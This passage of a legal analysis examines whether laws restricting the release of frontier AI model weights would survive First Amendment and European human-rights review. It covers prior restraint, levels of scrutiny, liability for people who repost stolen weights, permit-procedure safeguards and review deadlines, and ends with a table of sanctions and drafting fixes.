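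A defective permit procedure could therefore defeat a prosecution for unlawful release. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court still overturned his conviction because the procedure had too few safeguards. The company in Case A could use the same defence even if it had never applied for a permit.

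The legislature can reduce this risk by separating the offence from the permit procedure. The main offence would be knowingly publishing a model listed on the register, with an exception for written permission. The rule against publishing a model before its test results arrive should have its own section, because it is the clearest prior restraint in the scheme. If a court struck down that rule, prosecutors could still use the main offence. But a company could then publish a new model before anyone had tested it, so the main offence cannot fully replace the ban on publishing before test results arrive.

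Revoking a licence after an unlawful release punishes the company, but it can also stop future speech. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut down a newspaper over its past articles. But in *Alexander v. United States* (1993), it held that seizing a convicted man's chain of adult bookshops was not a prior restraint, because he could still open another shop with other money. A revocation should therefore stop a company from training and holding frontier models but leave it free to publish research and unrestricted models.

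### How strictly a court would review the rule

If a court decided that weights were not speech, the government would only need a rational reason for restricting them. It would have one.

If weights are speech but the rule is content-neutral (it does not depend on the ideas expressed), the court would apply intermediate scrutiny, as the courts in *Junger* and *Corley* chose to do for code. The government must then show that the rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. According to Mark and Scher, judges have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing a catastrophe should qualify. Under *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the government must also show that the danger is real, not conjectural.

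A court would apply strict scrutiny to a rule that depends on the content of speech. The government would then have to prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. Mark and Scher think tests for biological weapons may well trigger strict scrutiny, because the tester judges the text a model produces. A regulator can reduce this risk by measuring whether a model helps people complete a dangerous task and ignoring the opinions in its answers.

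Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to argue that a release law could pass even strict scrutiny. In that case the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from training terrorist organisations in law and peaceful negotiation, without proof that the organisations were planning an attack. The comparison is weaker than they suggest because an open-weight release goes to everyone, while the Court stressed that the law covered help given in coordination with named foreign organisations, not independent speech to the public.

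A release law limited to a short register of models would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. Its chances under strict scrutiny are uncertain and would depend on how well the test results connected each model to a grave harm. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and accepted that narrow tailoring need not be perfect. A restriction that covered too much would still fail. Hawley's Decoupling Act, for example, would be hard to defend as applied to a small translation model.

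A rule that covers too little can also fail, because a court may infer that the government does not take the danger seriously. A developer would ask why it cannot publish a model when Americans may freely download an equally capable Chinese one. The defence for models already matched by a lawful rival answers this objection, so the defence is fair and also helps the rule survive a constitutional challenge.

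### People who repost stolen material

The First Amendment gives more protection to people who pass on illegally taken material than to those who took it. During pay negotiations for Pennsylvania teachers, an unknown person secretly recorded a phone call between two union officials. The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to the media, and a radio host named Vopper played it on air. Wiretapping law forbade knowingly disclosing such recordings.

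In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment protected Vopper's broadcast of an illegally recorded conversation. Vopper had no part in the recording, obtained the tape lawfully and was discussing a matter of public concern. The government argued that punishing disclosure would discourage illegal recording, but the Court replied that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it. Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to limit the ruling, and the Court left open whether the First Amendment would also protect people who disclose trade secrets.

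*Bartnicki* does not help the company in Case A, which published its own model, or the employee and the thief, who took the weights themselves. A newspaper that lawfully receives leaked safety reports could rely on it. A person who reposts the weights could make the same argument, but he would be distributing a working model, not informing people about a public issue. The Third Circuit read *Bartnicki* as depending on the purpose of delivering the recording, which was to let others know what the speakers had said.

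Another DVD case gives the government some support. In 2003 the California Supreme Court reversed a 2001 appeals court decision in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* and held that the First Amendment did not prevent an injunction against posting DVD-unlocking code if the code was a trade secret. It found that the order was content-neutral and that the technical details were of little public concern. A court might be less willing to treat the most capable AI model as a private matter. A release law should therefore let people quote, describe and criticise leaked material, and forbid only sharing the restricted files.

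Websites have a separate defence. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The law would have made booksellers stock only books they had read. The same reasoning supports a safe harbour for hosts that act on a notice.

### What would make a permit rule defensible

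Mark and Scher list four safeguards for an administrative prior restraint: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They add that a content-neutral rule does not require these safeguards. This is slightly overstated, because in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for events in parks, the Supreme Court still expected clear standards and effective court review.

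In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit found the encryption licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and offered too little access to a court. Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no reasons and no criteria for lifting the controls, so it would have had similar problems if it had restricted publication.

The statute should require the regulator to publish its capability thresholds and approve any model that stays below them. It should bar the regulator from considering a company's ownership or the political content of its model's output. These rules would prevent officials from punishing a developer for criticising the government.

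The deadline is harder to set, because testing a model takes longer than watching a film. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading into it deadlines of 14 days for the government to go to court and 60 more for the court to decide. If testing took 30 days and the same limits followed, a developer might wait 104 days. Open models trail closed ones by about four months in general ability, so the review could take up most of the time in which a restriction would be useful. Romney's S. 5616 would have allowed 90 days for the official review alone.

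A better timetable might allow 30 days for testing, seven for the regulator to go to court and 30 for a decision, or 67 days in all. If a deadline was missed, the company could go straight to a judge, and the restriction would lapse unless the government proved within 14 days that the model met the published standard. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be dangerous, because nobody could undo the release.

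### How European courts would differ

European courts usually spend less time than US courts do deciding whether something counts as speech and which level of scrutiny applies. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a legal basis, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate. A court would ask whether a ban on release reduces the danger, whether a milder rule would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to research, business and expression.

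The European Convention on Human Rights allows some prior restraints, but judges examine them with particular care. *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) concerned British court orders that stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban for the period before the book was published in the United States, but not afterwards. A European restriction on a model would be similarly hard to justify once an equivalent model was lawfully available abroad.

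### Repairing each sanction

The table gives the main American constitutional weakness of each sanction, including the jury problem with fines.

| Sanction | Main constitutional weakness | Drafting change that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown or takedown order | It stops further publication before a full trial | Name the exact file; require a judge to confirm the order within three days; end it when a lawful rival catches up |
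| Fine | An agency that imposes it alone may violate the right to a jury | Make the government prove the violation in court |
| Suspension or revocation of a licence | It may silence a company because of past speech | Limit it to training and holding frontier models; leave research and unrestricted models alone |
| Criminal charge | An invalid permit procedure may void the conviction | Make knowing publication of a registered model a separate offence |
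| Penalty for reposting | *Bartnicki* may protect someone who took no part in the theft | Cover only restricted weights and listed software; exempt reporting and criticism |
| Penalty for a host | Fear of punishment may make it delete lawful material | Require a notice identifying the file; let users challenge its removal |
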